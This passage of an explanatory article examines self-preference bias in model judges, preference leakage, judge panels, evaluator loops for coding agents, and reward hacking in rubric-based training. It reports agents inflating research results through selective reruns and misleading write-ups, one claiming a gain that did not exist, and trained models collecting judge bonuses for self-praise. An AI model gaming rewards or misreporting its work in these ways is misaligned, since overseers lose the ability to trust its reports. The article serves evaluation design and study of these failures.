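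A judge can give its own model an unfair advantage even if it treats wrong answers to the same question alike, whoever wrote them. In an invented example, agents A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and A's model is also the judge. Both agents fail the same 10 questions, and each fails another 10 that the other answers correctly. The judge passes every correct answer. It also passes 60% of wrong answers to the 20 questions that A fails, but only 10% of wrong answers to questions that A can answer. It therefore passes 92 of A's answers and 87 of B's.

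All of A's failures are on questions the judge finds hard, so A gets 20 × 0.6 = 12 false passes. Only half of B's failures are on such questions, so B gets 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 7. A scores 92 and B scores 87, although they are equally good. Pombal and colleagues' ratio would be 60% / 35%, or 1.7, and the excess by Roytburg and colleagues' measure would be zero.

Both measurements would be correct, but they have different uses. The swap is needed to find out why a judge errs, or whether a model treats its own text differently. Checking whether a leaderboard is fair requires the false-pass rates on each agent's actual work, because the score includes the five undeserved points whatever caused them.

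### Pairs of equal quality

Swapping wrong answers tests a judge only on its failures. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers of about the same quality, so a fair judge would have no reason to prefer its own. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two others, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

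Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from equal pairs by two other models, and is the share in which the judge picks an answer designated in advance both times. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀.

The baseline is needed because a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers picks neither one twice. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β is +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a β of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a β close to zero. Seventeen of the biases were statistically significant.

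A β near zero can also mean that the judge can't tell better answers from worse ones. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven models got fewer than 80% of these right. Llama-3.2-3B, with a β of −0.001, got 51%. DeepSeek-R1 got 55%, which may reflect the required one-letter reply more than its ability. Of the 13 models that got at least 80%, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three did neither.

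The weak point is the claim that the answers are equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines equality. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. If the two scorers consistently overrate one model's answers, that model will seem to disfavour itself when it is only judging its own answers more accurately.

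The baseline can't completely remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a judge likes bullet points and uses them in its own answers. In pairs by other models, the designated answer is as likely to lack bullet points as to have them, so the taste largely cancels out of the baseline. But it remains in comparisons with the judge's own answers, so β will include it. Whether that should count as self-preference depends on whether the bullet points make the answers better.

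The direction of the bias also varies between studies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers here and was close to neutral on HealthBench, but it was 1.8 times as likely to approve its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models. An evaluator therefore has to measure a model's self-preference on the kind of work being judged, rather than rely on published figures.

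### How much a biased judge can distort a comparison

Suppose the firm in the invoicing example compares two agents, A and B, that write customer notes, and half of each agent's notes are good (all the numbers are invented). The judge uses the same model as agent A. It passes 90% of good notes from either agent, but it fails 70% of B's bad notes and only 50% of A's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
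| Good notes | 50% | 50% |
| Good notes that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Bad notes that the judge fails | 50% | 70% |
| Pass rate reported by the judge | 70% | 60% |

A's pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, and B's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The firm would see a ten-point lead for A where there is no difference. Marking more notes would only make the firm more confident of the wrong result.

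Correcting both pass rates with the judge's error rates on B's notes would widen the gap to 17 points, because B's rate would correctly fall to 50% but A's would fall only to about 67%.

The distortion depends on how much of the work is bad. When two agents are equally good, the false lead is the share of bad notes multiplied by the difference in false-pass rates, which here is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If 90% of the notes were good, the false lead would be two points, which can still decide a close comparison.

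To find the bias, people must identify bad notes from both agents without knowing which agent wrote them. With 50 bad notes from each agent, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference in false-pass rates would run from about 1 to 39 points, so a smaller sample could easily fail to show the difference.

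## Why judges favour their own work, and what reduces it

Suppose the firm finds that its judge passes more of agent A's bad notes than agent B's. The right remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting every note in one style may help if the judge favours A's phrasing, but not if the judge makes the same mistake as A about when the new rate starts. Researchers have tested several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same judge.

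### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then asked each model, in separate prompts, which of two summaries was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time without any training for the task.

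Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to identify their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with it. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. A model asked to identify its own summary may pick the one it rates higher.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) made it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, without retraining the judges. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, gave their reasons, and then judged pairs of answers in which only one was right. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognising it was correlated with choosing it (0.63). Replacing two words of that answer with synonyms made the judges less likely to recognise it and less likely to choose it. The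 same replacements had much less effect on models that had written neither answer, so the change can't be mainly because the synonyms made the answer worse.

### Preferring familiar text

A judge may also favour any text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p_N*, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p_i*).

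If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of 0.1, it would be 10. Text usually has a low perplexity for the model that wrote it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested model judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. Most of the judges favoured answers with lower perplexity (text more predictable to the judge) more strongly than people did. This preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written the answer, which suggests that authorship itself adds little.

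GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they didn't test whether perplexity explained its self-preference. They did find the same pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models judging other models' text.

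*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* is evidence against the explanation that judges favour familiar text, at least for one unusual task. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. If judges favoured whatever was familiar, they should have favoured their own selections. But their average preference for them was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after allowing for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. This doesn't refute Wataoka and colleagues, because consistently choosing certain story elements isn't the same as finding their wording predictable.

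### Agreeing with its own mistakes

Style does not appear to be the only cause of the bias. Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite the rival answer in its own words, so that both answers sounded like the judge, and recognition and self-preference both went up. With no difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer whose content they agreed with and identified it as their own. A clumsy paraphrase might also have weakened the rival's argument. The result fits the wrong-answer control in the previous section, where most of the apparent bias remained when another model's wrong answer replaced the judge's own.

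Wording still mattered, at least for the three stronger models. They were more likely to accept the rival's correct option when they had written the reasoning for it themselves. A judge can therefore favour a familiar argument even when it contradicts its earlier answer.

Shared beliefs are the hardest cause to remove, because a judge has to rely on what it believes to be true. If a judge has a false belief about a tax rate, for example, putting the right rate in the prompt can correct it, but hiding the author or changing the style can't.

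### Learning from related data

Developers often train new models on text written by stronger ones. If the stronger model later judges the new one, it may reward habits it passed on. In *Preference Leakage*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the first three models judge pairs of the trained copies.

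For each student, the score compares the win rate its own teacher gives it, *w*, with the average *m* of that rate and the one the rival teacher gives it:

leakage = (*w* − *m*) / *m*.

The final score is the average for the two students. If each student wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher, the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, GPT-4o and Gemini had a score of 23.6%, but GPT-4o and Llama had a score of about zero. Zero doesn't show that those two judges are fair, because a taste they share cancels out. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

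| Relation between the judge and the source of the data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The last figure may be too reassuring, because the judges were weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a judge that picked at random would score zero.

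Recognition doesn't explain these results. The teachers did no better than chance when asked to identify their students' text. A small classifier trained for the purpose matched text to the right teacher 82.4% of the time, so the text does contain traces of the teacher, and these seem to influence verdicts even when the judge can't identify the student. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. It grew with the share of related training data, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

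### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing the authors' names has no drawback, and some labels clearly distort scores. In its second experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels* paired a judge's own selection with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally. It labelled each "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect.

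Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels. The effect was weaker and less consistent in a smaller test on research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

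But hiding names leaves most of the bias in place. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, showing the names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places out of eight on a sample of 200 questions. This may not conflict with the label study, because a model might not recognise an answer as its own from a product name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", whereas the label "your own selection" is explicit.

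An agent that reviews its work in the same conversation also sees that work as its own. Neither study tested this, but it is easy to avoid by starting the judge in a new conversation that contains only the task and the output.

### Using a judge from another family

Using a different model from the same company as the judge is probably not enough to avoid this bias. Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four families. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, close to the 1.22 places by which they favoured their own answers. The researchers caution that the family figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show that judges favour the other model in their family.

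The two averages do suggest that judges favour the other model in their family. Without that preference, the family average should have been only about 0.6. To produce both averages, a judge would have to move its own answer up by about 1.4 places and its relative's by about 1.2. This assumes that the family average gives both judges equal weight. The preference could still reflect shared medical beliefs instead of a shared style.

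A judge from another family avoids the most direct connection, and the table from Li and colleagues suggests that leakage falls as models become less closely related. But the best unrelated judge may be worse at finding faults, and some connections remain hidden because developers rarely disclose which models' text they trained on. The size of the problem also varies widely between judges, from 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, so a firm should measure it before giving up an otherwise better judge.

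### Adding more judges

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

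independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Five were already worth 1.96, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. The same measure for human annotators was 5.79.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But an evaluator without an answer key doesn't know which member is best, and the average member of the main panel was right only about 68% of the time, so a panel is useful protection against picking a poor judge. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The tests used short language questions and several older models as judges, so the figures may not carry over to agents' work. A test of preferences between pairs of answers did give a similar result, though,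 of 2.0 votes.

A panel dilutes one judge's self-preference but doesn't remove it. Ansari and colleagues' overall ranking averages eight judges and puts GPT-5.6 Sol (average rank 4.30) ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (4.39). Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answer changes the averages to about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead. Evaluators should always leave these votes out, since doing so takes no extra work. However, this doesn't help when the other judges miss the same faults, as they often did when Pombal and colleagues' panel judged GPT-5's code.

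### Rewriting the answers

The effect of rewriting depends on which model does it. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, two-word replacements chosen by another model reduced the bias. When the judge itself paraphrased the rival answer, the bias grew.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Compared with outside judges, Llama-3.1-8B had overrated itself by 18.7 points before the rewriting and did so by 7.2 points afterwards. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figure fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because having one model rewrite everything may make the answers more equal in quality, which by itself shrinks the measured bias of a judge that is partly guessing.

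Li and colleagues found that removing the original style reduced preference leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and removing the original formatting reduced it to 9.8%. But general paraphrasing didn't help in a separate test on pairs that people had labelled. The share of pairs a related student should have lost but won, minus the share it should have won but lost, rose slightly from 17.8 to 18.7 points.

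Rewriting needs at least one extra call per answer, plus a check that the facts haven't changed. It also removes evidence the firm needs if it wants to judge style. For example, DeepSeek might turn a confusing customer note into a clear one.

### Giving the judge facts and narrower questions

Reference answers directly address blind spots that the judge shares with the model it is judging. None of these experiments measured how much references reduce self-preference, but the low leakage on mathematics questions suggests that the bias matters less when the right answer is clear. Someone has to write and check the reference, and if the judge's own model writes it, the reference can contain the same mistake. The judge's preferences in tone and structure will remain even with a reference.

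Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of the five. On four models with a strong preference for their own work, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The bias fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average reduction for the other three was less than a fifth. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before, but the method used more computation. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first didn't reliably help.

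Removing the criteria altogether didn't reduce the bias in Ansari and colleagues' study. Another option is to drop only the criteria on which judges disagree, but none of these studies tested that. Judges can also agree on a wrong answer. On Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those. Dropping criteria also changes what the score measures. Judges may disagree most about whether a customer would understand the note, which is the question the firm needed a judge for. The firm would do better to rewrite that criterion or have a person assess it.

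### Recalibrating or retraining the judge

Recalibration adjusts the verdicts after the judge has given them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small neural network to bring the ratings of ten judges closer to their average. The network uses the similarity between each answer and the one the judge would have written to adjust how much each comparison affects the ratings. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own models ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards the range was from 15% below to 4% above.

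On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings also rose, from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the plain average of all ten judges' ratings reached 0.89, so an evaluator who has already paid for ten judges could use their average and skip the network. These correlations are imprecise because only ten models were rated.

Zhang and colleagues warn that consensus also fails when most judges share a bias. When they retrained the network without information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another slightly more than with the full method, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, worse than with no adjustment.

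Calibration against a separate set of examples had the largest effect among the remedies Li and colleagues compared. It reduced the error on human-labelled pairs from 17.8 to 7.3 points, whereas the error was 18.3 points when instructions were added to the prompt. However, calibration requires additional examples, and more than a third of the bias remained.

Changing the model itself is harder, because it requires access for training. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same data and found that both favoured themselves less. Two models that learn from the same data will probably write more alike, so each has less of its own style to prefer. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that a judge will also favour text from models that share its training data. If an evaluator used those two models to judge their own work against a third model's, both could be biased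 against the third.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to give a judge's score less weight when the judge assigns the text a high probability. They didn't test this, and it needs token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

### Choosing a judge when every strong model is related

Suppose every strong judge available to the firm belongs to the same model family as agent A or agent B, while a weaker model from a third company is related to neither. Half of each agent's notes are good, and both judges below pass 90% of the good ones (the numbers are invented).

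| | Strong judge, related to A | Weaker judge, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| A's bad notes that it passes | 15% | 40% |
| B's bad notes that it passes | 5% | 40% |
| Reported pass rate for A | 52.5% | 65% |
| Reported pass rate for B | 47.5% | 65% |

The weaker judge gives the fairer comparison, since the agents are equally good. The strong judge is much better at stopping bad notes from reaching customers, even when a related model wrote them. The firm therefore has to decide what it needs the verdicts for, and may need a different judge for each purpose.

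1. Let programs check whatever they can, and give the judge the facts it needs for the rest.

2. Write down how each possible judge is related to each agent: the same model, the same series, the same family, or training on the other's text. If the developer doesn't disclose the training data, treat a connection as possible.

3. Run every possible judge on notes from each agent that people have labelled blind, in a new conversation and without names, and record its error rates separately for each agent.

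4. To screen one agent's work, choose the judge that misses the fewest bad notes without rejecting too many good ones, even if it is related to the agent. To compare agents, choose one whose error rates are similar for both, provided that it can tell good notes from bad.

5. If no judge passes that test, use two strong judges, one related to A and one to B. Should the judge related to B still prefer A, a bias towards B can't explain its verdict. Check the labelled notes before relying on this, because some models are harder on their own work than on others'.

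6. Send people the cases on which the two judges disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. If the judges put the agents in different orders, base the comparison on human labels.

7. Repeat the test on labelled notes whenever the firm changes the judge or either agent.

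## Using verdicts to stop or train an agent

In the examples so far, verdicts have described finished work. When a verdict determines whether an agent stops, tries again or earns a reward in training, the agent works towards a favourable verdict, and the judge's errors affect the result.

Suppose the firm in the invoicing example tells its agent to rewrite the customer note until the judge passes it. The judge passes 90% of good notes and 30% of bad ones (invented numbers). If the agent can only write bad notes, the chance that one passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, provided that the judge's mistakes on different drafts are independent. Often they aren't. A judge that detects a wrong date in one draft will probably detect it in the next, which lowers the figure. But an agent that reads the judge's reasons can fix only the faults the judge reported and leave the ones it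 missed, which raises the figure. Failing a good note also does harm, because the agent then keeps changing a note that was already good.

### When the agent decides that it has finished

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent stop when it decides the work is done. VentureBeat describes a coding agent that finished moving a program to a new system with every indicator green, but several pieces had never compiled, and nobody noticed for days.

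Epoch AI's InnovationEval shows how far an agent's account of its success can be from the measured result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new way of training language models. The standard was a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither agent had seen. The agents started from a strong existing method and had no internet access.

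Neither method came close to matching the human-made improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only legitimate changes, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, though Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best result. If a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above average. The transcripts show that both agents knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both agents also described their methods at length without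 making clear that the methods had little effect or came from existing work. A rule that stopped each agent when it reported a gain would have accepted both results. An evaluator can prevent the inflation from reruns by fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging all their scores.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published technique without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. These results come from a single research problem, so the 15% is weak evidence about research in general, but the misleading reports are harder to dismiss because they came from two companies' models.

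*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar gap between finished work and good work. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. They also lacked the judgment to tell when they had adequately solved a problem, which an agent needs to decide when to stop.

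### A stated end condition and a separate evaluator

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use a separate model to decide when the agent should stop. The user types `/goal` followed by a condition. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn. This model returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent continues and uses the reason as guidance. If it is "met" or "impossible", the agent stops.

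The evaluator uses only the transcript and doesn't run commands or open files, so the condition must be one that the agent's own output can prove. Anthropic recommends stating a measurable end state and how to prove it, such as "npm test exits 0" ("npm test" runs a JavaScript project's tests). The user should also state anything that mustn't change along the way, and can include a limit such as 20 turns.

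For the invoicing program, the condition might be that `pytest` ends with exit code 0 and reports 40 passed tests, that no test file has changed, and that the agent ran the tests after its last edit. Without the last requirement, the evaluator could accept a test result from before that edit. Even with it, the agent still determines what the evaluator sees by choosing which commands to run. The exit code from a pipeline could also mislead both the agent and the evaluator.

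Claude Code also lets users attach a script that runs after every turn. The script is the safer option when a program can check the condition, because it can run a clean copy of the tests itself. The evaluator model is more useful for conditions that are hard to program, such as whether the agent has dealt with every complaint in a list.

An "impossible" verdict can stop a run when a test is faulty and no honest solution can pass it. Without this verdict, an agent that must continue until it passes can only waste money or cheat. But a wrong "impossible" verdict ends a run that might have succeeded, so a person should read the reason for it before abandoning the task.

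OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Using Goals in Codex* also calls for a completion condition, a way to check it, and constraints. According to VentureBeat, however, OpenAI lets the working model decide when it has finished unless users add their own evaluator. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that separating the working model from the evaluator is sound design but not new. He thinks such loops work best when the end state is verifiable, as in repairing a broken set of tests, and that a person should make the decision when the work needs design judgment.

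### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, who had tried using a model judge for design as well. He had noticed that agents confidently praised their own mediocre designs. A separate evaluator was still lenient towards model-written work, but he found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

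He began with web pages and gave both agents the same four criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluator asks |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Do colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole? |
| Originality | Did the designer make deliberate choices, or use templates and stock parts? |
| Craft | Are spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type technically sound? |
| Functionality | Can users find the main actions and complete their tasks? |

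Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality. He also showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its judgments closer to his. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, used it, and wrote a critique for the builder. It repeated this 5 to 15 times per page, and the whole process took up to four hours.

The pages generally improved, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so a loop like this should keep every version. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first drafts were better than pages made without the criteria, presumably because the builder had read them. One phrase in the criteria, "the best designs are museum quality", had the side effect of pushing the pages towards one particular look.

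For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The builder then worked on one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before writing code for each sprint, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed on what "done" meant. After the builder wrote the code, the evaluator clicked through the running application and graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each grade had a hard threshold, and if any fell below it, the sprint failed and the builder got a list of faults.

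One request was for a program for making retro video games. The planner expanded it to 16 features in ten sprints, and the agreement for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria for the level editor. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* reproduces some of the evaluator's findings. One was that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. The code for filling the rectangle existed, but nothing triggered it, so someone skimming the code might have assumed that the feature worked.

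In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its instructions to prevent them. The final version still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that it hadn't explored thoroughly. Because he compared the verdicts with his own opinion and reported no error rates, it is hard to say how good the evaluator became.

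A single agent given the same request took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, but the full system's game was playable, though a wall blocked the player's way. Each was run once, and the full system also had the planner, so the comparison doesn't show what the evaluator contributed.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, could build for over two hours without sprints, so Rajasekaran removed them and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that the model now handled reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The evaluator was less helpful on musical taste because Claude can't hear.

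Whether to keep an evaluator therefore depends on how often the builder fails. Suppose an evaluation costs $20 and a fault that reaches users costs $200 to repair (invented numbers). If the builder leaves such a fault in 30% of runs and the evaluator catches two-thirds of them, the evaluator saves 0.3 × 2/3 × $200 = $40 per run in repairs. If a better builder leaves a fault in only 6% of runs, the saving is $8, less than the cost of the evaluation. A firm can estimate these rates by switching the evaluator off for a sample of runs and having people check the results.

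### Training on a rubric

A verdict has a more lasting effect when a developer trains a model on it. Developers can use tests as rewards for code, but for medical advice or a customer note they increasingly use a judge's verdicts on a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

reward = (points for good features present + points for faults avoided) / (all points, ignoring minus signs).

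The customer note's rubric had four criteria worth 3, 3, 2 and 2 points. A six-point penalty for any false statement about rates or dates brings the total to 16. A note that gets the refund rule wrong but meets the other three criteria earns 7/16, or 44%. A blank page earns 8/16, or 50%, because it contains no jargon and no false statements.

The reward is therefore a poor measure of absolute quality, but the usual form of reinforcement learning uses only the differences within a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage, which decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

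*A_i* = (*R_i* − μ) / σ,

where *R_i* is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group of answers that all get full marks therefore teaches the model as little as a group of attempts that all fail. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 steps of one training run, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2% of the prompts.

In the same paper, some answers included claims that they were correct, and the judge could give them high marks for it. The scores fell when the researchers had a judge regrade the answers, give no credit for such claims, and quote supporting text for each criterion about content.

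### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers detect this during training by grading the same answers with a second, better judge that plays no part in the rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the answers.

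The main measure is the share of newly gained credit, weighted by points, that all three panel members reject. Credit is new if the model has gained it since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rise is better evidence of reward hacking than the starting level, because it means a growing share of what the model was learning existed only in the judge's verdicts. The starting level alone isn't evidence, since a weak judge's inconsistent verdicts also produce new credit.

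Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer never stated, or gave credit for the right topic without the right claim. A firm could test its own judge for these mistakes with a customer note that mentions refunds but not which rate applies to them.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded the two scores more often, every 20 steps. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the outside check. On difficult medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, so a developer watching only GPT-4o-mini's score would have seen steady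 progress while the model got worse.

Sonnet may be stricter in general, so the gap between the two scores proves little. But a constant difference in strictness couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. Sonnet might have given lower scores to some style that became more common during training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out from the scores alone.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of this doubt by planting a known fault in the judge. Their reward is

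*J*_biased = *J*_clean + 0.5*b*,

where *J*_clean is an ordinary judge's score and *b* is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The researchers can therefore see when a small Qwen3 model starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers. This happened in six of eight experiments, between step 68 and step 478.

How soon the model began to exploit a feature depended on how that feature related to answer quality. In the experiments on following instructions, certain words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the model began to exploit them around step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model didn't begin to exploit it until about step 478. A short trial can therefore miss a flaw that a longer one would expose. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after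 training without the planted fault, and 36.1 after training with a fault that rewarded self-praise.

### When the judge follows a bad rubric

A better judge reduces these errors, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

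On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% concerned errors to avoid. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The study didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and it trained each configuration only once. Models, rather than people, made the comparison without the rubric.

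For the firm's customer note, the equivalent would be a page that contains every required fact, each surrounded by warnings and definitions. The penalty for false statements and a length limit would both help. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach more systematically and repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. But nobody can list every way a note might be bad, so the firm should also compare some notes without the rubric.

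Yang and colleagues propose keeping the rubric fixed but dropping a random subset of its criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, but no single trick is guaranteed to earn points every time. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions.

| Criteria removed at each step | Best score during training | Average score, steps 400–600 |
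|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have kept 67.5%, ten points more than the best late average in the table. A developer who can run occasional checks with a better judge should use them to decide when to stop, whether or not they also remove criteria.

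Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper stopping signal. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable it finds those answers with the rubric hidden:

Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it).

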